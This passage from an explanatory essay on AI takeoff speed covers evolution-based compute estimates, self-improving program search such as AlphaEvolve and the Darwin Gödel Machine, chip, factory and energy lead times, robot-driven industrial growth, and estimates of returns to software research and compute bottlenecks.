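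They gave the required speed as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, a range often associated with Bostrom. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10³⁴. Cotra's figure is a total, so comparing it with these speeds requires multiplying them by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. The table compares the totals with the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

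| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of the largest 2025 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 3 × 10³⁸ | 600 billion |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 600 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

All the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 would need about 100 billion years, or seven times the age of the universe, to perform 10⁴¹ operations. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the compute available for training has been growing 3.6-fold a year. If that growth continued, a training run would reach Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ in about 26 years, but the cost would exceed any possible budget long before then.

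Nobody is going to repeat evolution neuron by neuron on existing hardware, but Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could leave out much of it. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It often works against intelligence, because a clever brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Engineers could select for reasoning alone, using a series of increasingly hard tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these changes would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

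Their uncertainty is too wide to settle whether simulating evolution is feasible. Cotra's figure is about 14 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2025, so evolution would remain far out of reach if the computation could be cut by 5 orders of magnitude, but would be easily within reach if it could be cut by 25. Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a realistic environment would be necessary, since programs can learn in very abstract surroundings, but a physically exact one would take far more computation than the brains.

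The success of ordinary training suggests that evolution's results could be reached with vastly less computing. On Cotra's figures, the largest training runs of 2025 did as much computing in months as the world's animals did in 50 seconds. Those runs produced models that could write useful software, while evolution changes almost nothing in 50 seconds.

One reason is that training is far better directed than natural selection. Training calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. Selection supplies much less information, since an animal either leaves offspring or doesn't.

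Another reason is that models learn from human-written text and code, so they start from the results of evolution and thousands of years of culture. This helps much more in reaching human level than in going beyond it, because there is no comparable body of superhuman work to learn from. Beyond human level, a seed AI would have to rely more on trying things and checking the results. Models already learn this way in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often do the checking.

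### Whether evolution was lucky

The argument assumes that evolution's success is evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom objected to this assumption. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened on every planet, because the planets where it failed have no intelligent observers. The fact that humans evolved therefore cannot by itself show that intelligence is easy to evolve.

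Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every such being comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our existence is no evidence of whether that is easy or hard. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. Someone who initially thought the easy and hard cases equally likely would then consider the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely.

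The Self-Indication Assumption rescues the argument, but it also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. It seems unwise to base a forecast about AI on an assumption with that implication.

Evidence undistorted by the selection effect is more useful. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever along separate lines. Humans could have existed without any of these animals, so the animals' intelligence is evidence that, once nervous systems exist, evolution can get at least that far without extraordinary luck.

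The timing of evolution is informative too. Shulman and Bostrom describe an example by Hanson in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, some of which would normally take far longer, and only those who succeed report their times. Among the successes, a lock that takes 100 hours on average and one that takes a million years would both seem to have taken about 15 or 20 minutes. We therefore can't infer from the reports how hard the hard locks were, but we can infer something about how many there were, because successful people tend to finish closer to the deadline when there are more hard locks.

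The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and humans appeared about 80% of the way through the habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. If there were seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that ever produce intelligence would produce it this early. If there were twenty, only about 1% would. The number of hard steps is therefore probably small, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

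Yudkowsky went further and thought that interval was too short for even one hard step to be plausible. If he is right, the path from chimpanzee to human was about as easy as it looks. That path is the part of the evolutionary record that matters most for takeoff, so the luck objection weakens the claim that human-level AI is possible more than the claim that progress near human level would be quick. The first claim no longer depends much on evolution, because AI has already come a long way.

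### Slow tests

A digital generation is short only if the test is short. Five million years of human evolution is about 250,000 generations of 20 years each. The table shows how long the same number of generations would take on a computer.

| Time to make and test one generation | Time for 250,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 days |
| 1 minute | 6 months |
| 5 hours | 143 years |
| 100 days | 68,000 years |

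More chips allow more candidates in each generation, but they do not shorten a test that has to run from start to finish. A one-second test suits a small program with a clear score, while a large training run typically takes a hundred days. If a seed AI had to train a full model to test each change, it would complete only about 36 generations in ten years, and each would have to make as much progress as 7,000 generations of natural selection.

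The argument is more plausible than it sounds, because natural selection is so inefficient. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. A laboratory can put an improvement into every copy of its next model. Selection can spread many genes at the same time, but it can't spread a gene that is useful only in combination with another until the other is common.

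Understanding also makes possible designs that selection almost never reaches. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times because a partly formed wheel is useless, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building any of it.

Laboratories try most changes on small models first, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. How fast a seed AI could improve therefore also depends on how well results from small models predict results from large ones.

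### Programs that evolve programs

Several systems now run this kind of search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described one from Google DeepMind in which a language model takes the place of random mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains how it works:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any candidate.
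2. The language model takes some of the better programs found so far and rewrites parts of them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best ones become the starting material for the next round.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a more capable one to produce better ideas. It typically needs thousands of candidates, while FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, needed millions. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. That problem is hardly comparable in difficulty to the ones these systems work on, but the fall from millions to thousands in two years shows how much better-informed variation can reduce the number of candidates needed.

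AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the record for general number systems had stood at 49 since 1969. The method extends to larger matrices by repeatedly dividing them into smaller blocks. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it uses about 12% fewer multiplications than the old method.

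Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries feed back into AI development. Google Cloud reports that it found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also made an important piece of code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but small for a takeoff. If every cycle made AI development 1% more efficient, a thousandfold gain would take almost 700 cycles.

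The improvements also mostly do not feed back into the system that produces them. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve's language model does not learn from the search. The programs get better, but the model that rewrites them stays the same until Google trains a new one. Another system, TTT-Discover, goes further by adjusting its model's parameters to suit the problem it is working on.

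The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to the original idea of a seed AI. It is a coding agent that edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one, lets it rewrite itself, and tests the result on programming problems. Even agents that score poorly can stay in the archive, because a later improvement may build on them. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a test of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

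Each round therefore took about four hours on average. The new agents were better at editing files and comparing several attempted solutions, but they all used the same language model, whose parameters never changed. The final score roughly matched that of the best hand-designed open-source agents of the time. A single run of 80 rounds can't show where the gains would have stopped. But an agent of this kind can only make better use of the model it has, so Ord's expectation that such gains soon run out seems reasonable.

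AlphaEvolve was still producing new results in 2026. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used it on a central problem in theoretical computer science, finding the value of ω (omega). Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. The method taught in schools gives an exponent of 3, the 1969 method about 2.81, and later methods less than 2.4.

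The researchers had AlphaEvolve rewrite their existing program for finding smaller upper bounds on ω. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one graphics chip. The search worked better when each new program started from its parent's best solution instead of from scratch. It found a new record bound, which the researchers confirmed with exact arithmetic.

Gains on any fixed problem must eventually level off, because the best possible answer sets a limit, but new records have continued to appear across problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems, which suggests that progress on such problems does not depend on one company's methods. These systems have not shown acceleration, where one improvement makes the next come faster.

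People also do much of the work outside the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Even if a search can test a candidate in five hours, it is of limited use until its users have decided what to test for.

This difficulty would be greater for a seed AI. A computer can count multiplications exactly, but it has no such score for skill at AI research. The most direct test would be to let each candidate do research and see what it discovers, which could take weeks or months. A quicker test would have to use a substitute, such as a set of programming problems, and the search would then favour systems that are good at the substitute.

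## Physical limits on the speed of improvement

AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than people would still have to wait for training runs and experiments to finish and for factories to be built. A few of these waits follow from the laws of physics, but most are lead times that depend on how people and companies work now. Better planning, more money or robots could shorten these lead times, possibly during the takeoff itself.

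### Training runs

Training a new leading AI model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An Epoch AI researcher gave a similar figure, up to 90 days, in a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*.

Training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, Epoch AI found, but it would not pay to let them grow much further. A laboratory that waits before starting can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run ends up behind a shorter one that started later. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* treats this as a choice of when to start, given a fixed deadline. If progress in chips and algorithms compounds at a rate g, the value of a run of length T that ends at the deadline is proportional to

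T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. These rates give a g of about 1.4 per year, so the best length is 8.6 months, which leading developers would reach around 2027.

If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same formula would give a best training run length of about a month. Training runs therefore set a minimum length for an improvement cycle, but that minimum would probably fall as progress sped up. With shorter runs, each model would get less compute unless the laboratory also got more chips.

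The training run that produces a finished model is only the last step. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also run small experiments, generate training data, and train models they never release. A software cycle therefore takes longer than three months unless the company prepares the next model while the current one is training.

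### Chips, factories and power

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to bring it up to full production. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, gave these figures in April 2026, according to the semiconductor industry site SemiWiki. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years in all.

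Designing a new chip for an existing process is quicker. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's customers now start working with the company at least two to three years in advance, which roughly indicates how long a design cycle takes.

The gain from a new chipmaking process can be modest. At the same speed, chips made with TSMC's next process, A14, will use 25% to 30% less power than chips made with the one before it. At 30% per generation, cutting power tenfold would take six or seven generations. Chips can also improve through better design.

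The chips then need a building and electricity. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, hundreds of planned data centres would each draw more than 300 megawatts, and builders often finish such sites in two or three years. The think tank expects AI to need 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity by the early 2030s, enough for roughly 75 to 100 sites the size of New Carlisle.

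None of these times is fixed. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes in the 2026 series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. A chip factory is much harder to build, but TSMC can also raise output without building anything, and is converting equipment from an older process to make more of its 3-nanometre chips.

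### Experiments

Experiments on AI software run on computers, but developing better chips, materials and medicines requires physical tests, which vary widely in length. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes. An advanced factory takes roughly three months to process a test wafer, the silicon disc on which it prints chips, and a field trial of a crop takes a growing season.

A clever experimenter needs fewer tests. Suppose engineers have to choose settings for ten steps in making a chip, with three options for each, and every test takes three months. Testing the 30 options one after another would take seven and a half years. Testing them in parallel would take three months, but would miss cases where the best setting for one step depends on the setting for another. Testing every combination would catch those cases, but there are 59,049 combinations, which is too many to test. If a simulation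 narrowed them to a hundred, the engineers could test these in two or three rounds, learning from each, and finish in six to nine months.

The total could not fall below three months, because someone would still have to make a real chip to check the simulation. Simulations also depend on earlier experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, replaced much laboratory work, but it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over decades.

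Much of the disagreement about what superintelligence could do is over how far it could avoid slow tests. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. In the fast view she describes, a superintelligent AI would need months or less to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. To do so, it would have to skip nearly all the tests that people would have run in sequence, or find much quicker substitutes.

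Most of the schemes, though, define takeoff as ending with superior thinking, and it does not require new physical technology. Slow laboratory work would delay takeoff mainly if the AI needed better chips to reach that point.

### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, called the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At full speed, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, which works out to about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation. That is about 120 million times the limit for a single bit, but one operation involves many bits.

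Estimates of how much chips can still improve differ widely. Forethought thinks chip technology could improve about a millionfold before reaching the Landauer limit, and about a hundredfold within the current kind of technology. *Brain Efficiency* puts graphics chips from 2021 within a factor of only 10 to 100 of their practical limit.

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts as the limit. The Landauer minimum applies only to a switch that works infinitely slowly or gets the answer wrong half the time. A fast, reliable switch needs about 50 times as much energy, and sending signals along the wires between switches uses more. If an 8-bit operation took a hundred erasures at the Landauer minimum, an H100 would use about a million times the minimum energy. If it instead took 100,000 reliable events in switches and wires, the H100 would use only about 20 times the minimum.

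*Brain Efficiency* gives the better guide to ordinary chips, which must be fast and reliable. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the Landauer limit, but nobody has made it practical for large-scale AI. Even a tenfold improvement would matter a great deal to a takeoff, because an improvement of that size would take almost eight years at the recent pace of 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year.

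Heat limits how tightly designers can pack a chip. An H100 gives off several hundred times as much heat per square centimetre as strong sunlight delivers to the ground. Chips are flat largely because a cooler has to reach the whole surface. *Brain Efficiency* predicts that perhaps a hundred times as many transistors could fit in the same area, but that the energy each one uses will fall less than tenfold, so a chip that used them all at once would overheat. Heat also limits the speed of thought. The essay estimates that an artificial brain of human size and efficiency would give off about 10 watts at the brain's own speed and about 10 megawatts at a million times that speed.

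The speed of light matters much less to the length of takeoff. A message and its reply take about a fifth of a second to travel through optical fibre between opposite sides of the Earth. That would be a serious delay for an AI whose parts had to exchange data constantly, but almost 40 million such exchanges could fit into a three-month training run.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought divides the ways AI could speed up its own development into three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip-technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Existing factories can then produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips, and mine the raw materials for them.

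Forethought measures the results in effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Its estimates assume that nothing like regulation or war gets in the way:

| Loops at work | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸ |
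| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10²³, using energy captured on Earth |

The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can produce the training data themselves. Chip research depends more on physical tests and on skills that experts pass on to apprentices.

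The delays within a loop vary too. Nvidia can often start printing a new design at once, while an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until someone has built and installed them. Forethought's estimate of "many months" for chip technology covers only the time after the research is finished, while TSMC's five to seven years for a new process includes the research, which AI might speed up.

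### The slowest loop that takeoff needs

Suppose superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of the first human-level system. Suppose also that:

- A software cycle takes four months, one for experiments and three for training, and makes software four times as efficient.
- A chip design cycle takes two and a half years and makes each chip about 3.2 times as powerful.
- A round of factory building takes four years and multiplies the number of chips by about 3.2.

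Software improvements might supply the whole thousandfold gain, or they might run out at a hundredfold, in which case the last factor of ten would have to come from hardware.

| What takeoff needs | Software | Hardware | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software alone | Five cycles | None | 1 year 8 months |
| Software and new chip designs | Four cycles, finished after 16 months | Two design cycles | 5 years |
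| Software and new factories | Four cycles, finished after 16 months | Two rounds of building | 8 years |

A slow loop, such as designing chips or building factories, affects the length of takeoff only if takeoff depends on it. If better software is enough, takeoff ends before a factory begun at the start could open. If takeoff needs new chip designs, halving the design cycle saves two and a half years, while doubling the speed of software research saves no time. Knowing how far software can go without more hardware would therefore improve a forecast more than a better estimate of how long factories take.

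The hardware rows assume that each round has to finish before the next can start, but companies usually overlap rounds. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028 and of two further versions in 2029, even though a new process takes five to seven years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that production of AI chips has been doubling roughly every year. If the world's stock of chips grew at that rate, it would increase tenfold in 3.3 years instead of eight years.

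Long lead times thus still allow rapid growth that companies have already planned, and mainly delay the response to unexpected events. If human-level AI arrived in January 2027 and TSMC immediately started work on extra factories, these would reach full production between 2030 and 2032. Only new factories already under way would help sooner. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists three, which should start producing 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

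Forethought argues that the slowest loop need not limit the speed of takeoff for long, because progress in the faster loops would help shorten the slower ones. If the 16 months of software progress in the example cut a round of factory building from four years to one, the last path would take three years and four months instead of eight. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a large software explosion shortens the slower loops, and takeoff never noticeably slows down. In another, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further AI progress depends on slow industrial growth.

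80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on AI, finds a similar division among people who study takeoff. Those who think software is the most important feedback loop tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who think chips and robots are most important expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

### Robots that build factories

If AI could do all cognitive work, it could operate robots, and robots could build more robots. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how quickly such an economy could grow using only the production methods of 2017. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.

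The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. The calculation is simple for an economy with a single product. If machines worth $100 can make $60 worth of new machines in a year, after replacing those that wear out, the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 per year and doubles in about 14 months. With 400 industries, the method finds the mixture of products, such as steel, machinery and electricity, that lets all the industries grow together at the highest rate.

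Labour is what prevents this today, since a new factory is useless without workers. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how each further allowance lengthens the doubling time:

| Costs and delays included | Factories running around the clock with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
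|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Time to install equipment and put up buildings | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

An economy could not start growing this fast immediately. The United States makes many consumer goods but relatively few machine tools, so it would first have to build up the industries that equip other industries. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes four to five years to double under the most plausible assumptions, and about half as long to double again. With a one-year delay in construction and 30% of output going to investment, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

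Other estimates of the doubling time are similar or much shorter. 80,000 Hours cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise growth to 30% a year, which would double output every 2.6 years. Binder also finds that, after decades of engineering advances, solar power systems designed to last only a year might double every ten days to a month. He accepts that chips and robots, which have longer supply chains, could slow the rest of the economy. Forethought notes that fruit flies, including their brains, double in days, but doubts that this shows machines could make general-purpose chips as quickly.

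Critics of the forecast of yearly doubling object that some tasks may remain beyond robots. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Critics also argue that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time. A third objection is that governments might forbid the expansion, though Binder thinks the profits and military advantage would tempt at least one of them to allow it.

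The objection most relevant to takeoff came from a reader commenting on the series, who suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be too complex, and its lead times too long, to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity can make up for longer lead times. But he said he had not investigated this in detail, and that one of his broader categories could hide a bottleneck.

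His calculations partly support this. Raising the average delay for buildings from six months to two years lengthens the doubling time only from about 13 months to 17. But that result assumes that every industry expands in proportion. If the number of advanced chips could double only every three years, the supply of AI would grow at that rate no matter how many steel mills the robots built. A takeoff that depended on more chips would also have to go through the slow early years, when there are few robots and most construction still relies on people.

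### If compute grows more slowly

The compute used to train AI may not keep growing as fast as it has. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and that source could end around 2027. If compute per training run has been growing 3.6-fold a year, and longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 2.6-fold a year without them. A tenfold increase would then take 2.4 years instead of 1.8. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once, if they can get them. TechSoda expects chip supply to stay tight for about three years.

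Manufacturers are trying to prevent a shortage. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in April to $60–64 billion in July, and said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

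Their model combines two assumptions. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve according to Jones's research equation, with experimental compute in place of research labour. In the long run this gives

growth rate of time horizon = γ(1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here γ (gamma) measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and r is again λ/β. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

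The researchers tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly straight lines of similar slope, as predicted, although the lines flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers did not consider the test decisive because it was so small.

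When the model is applied to OpenAI's spending projections as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than under the old trend. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

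These delays depend heavily on leaving research labour out of the equation, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version that includes labour. Suppose r is 1, labour and experimental compute matter equally to research, and both have been growing at the same rate. If the growth rate of compute then halves while that of labour stays the same, the time horizon's growth rate falls by 37.5%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. If AI researchers also double the growth rate of labour, the time horizon's growth rate falls by only 12.5%. Labour would have to grow at 2.5 times its previous rate to cancel the slowdown.

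## Whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware

If better software alone could take AI from human level to superintelligence, takeoff would not have to wait for new chips or factories. It might then be a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays the same. This feedback loop could stall if good ideas became scarce too quickly, or if the AIs lacked the computing power to test their ideas.

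### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from the hardware surplus, which would probably let a company run the equivalent of millions of top researchers soon after AI can do all AI research. Even if the first systems were so inefficient that ten million copies did the work of only a few thousand people, Eth and Davidson expect better software to make them more efficient soon.

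Software has been improving fast. From 2012 to 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Eth and Davidson also count reductions in the compute needed to run models, and estimate that software efficiency doubles roughly every six months.

That speed could just reflect a growing number of researchers, so the case for an explosion depends on whether r, the returns to software research, exceeds 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives a rough estimate of r. The median algorithm in a broad survey improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That puts r at about 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in the figure.

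Researchers at Epoch AI have made more careful estimates for particular fields. The figure for language models comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures research effort by the number of published papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
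| Computer vision | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and an earlier one for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson thought that such figures understate r. The figures leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, and count only efficiency, although software research also produces new abilities. They judged that each omission might double r, which led to a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, again by judgement rather than measurement, because historical progress took place while computing power was growing.

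The range from 0.5 to 2 covers very different takeoffs. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Less than 5 months |
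| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

An r slightly below 1 would still allow a takeoff of a few years. Only the lowest values stretch it to decades.

Two more recent calculations give results near the fast end. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year or less, and about 20% that at least ten years would. It assumes that software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limits. Near those limits r must fall to zero, because more research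 could not improve the software further.

### Progress that depended on growing scale

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models rely on residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a neural network. These connections owe much to research on computer vision, which a count of language papers misses.

Another estimate uses OpenAI's staff and spending on compute to measure research inputs. Since late 2022, staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency had roughly tripled each year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96. The measure leaves out universities, where research inputs have probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

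A more serious problem for a takeoff on fixed hardware is that many past improvements only became useful as models grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed only a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. The research workforce grew faster than that, so r would be well below 1 if only the gains that don't depend on scale continued.

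Progress would not necessarily slow that much once hardware stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that laboratories developed algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of improvement. A figure from the same paper supports this. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. But people built much larger models during those years and could apply what they learned to small ones. A laboratory at the frontier with fixed hardware would have no larger models to learn from.

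### The compute bottleneck

A researcher with a new idea for training AI usually has to test it, which takes compute. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Economists represent this with a production function, which gives the output from a combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one for AI research, which can be written as:

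F = [wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is effective research effort, which replaces labour in Jones's equation. K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and w is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^w L^(1−w).

The table shows how many times as fast software would progress if a laboratory had a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips. It assumes that labour and compute have equal weight and that progress is proportional to F.

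| σ | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as fast | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No faster | No faster |

When σ is below 1, progress has a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed, however clever they are. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would not last long.

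Such a cap can lengthen takeoff from months to decades. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every six months, r is 1.4 and σ is 0.7. Even with unlimited AI researchers, progress would at first be only five times as fast as now, so the first doubling would take about five weeks. Each later doubling would take 64% longer than the one before, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could not rise any further. A thousandfold gain would take about 22 years, compared with less than five months for the same r without the bottleneck.

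Whitfill and Wu worked out what growth without limit requires in each case:

- If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour, 1 − w, has to exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves.

Ho and Whitfill consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let even a fixed number of human researchers set off an explosion. The middle condition is demanding too. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which suggests a w of two-thirds. That cuts the effective r for language models by a factor of three, from 1.9 to about 0.6.

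### Cheaper experiments

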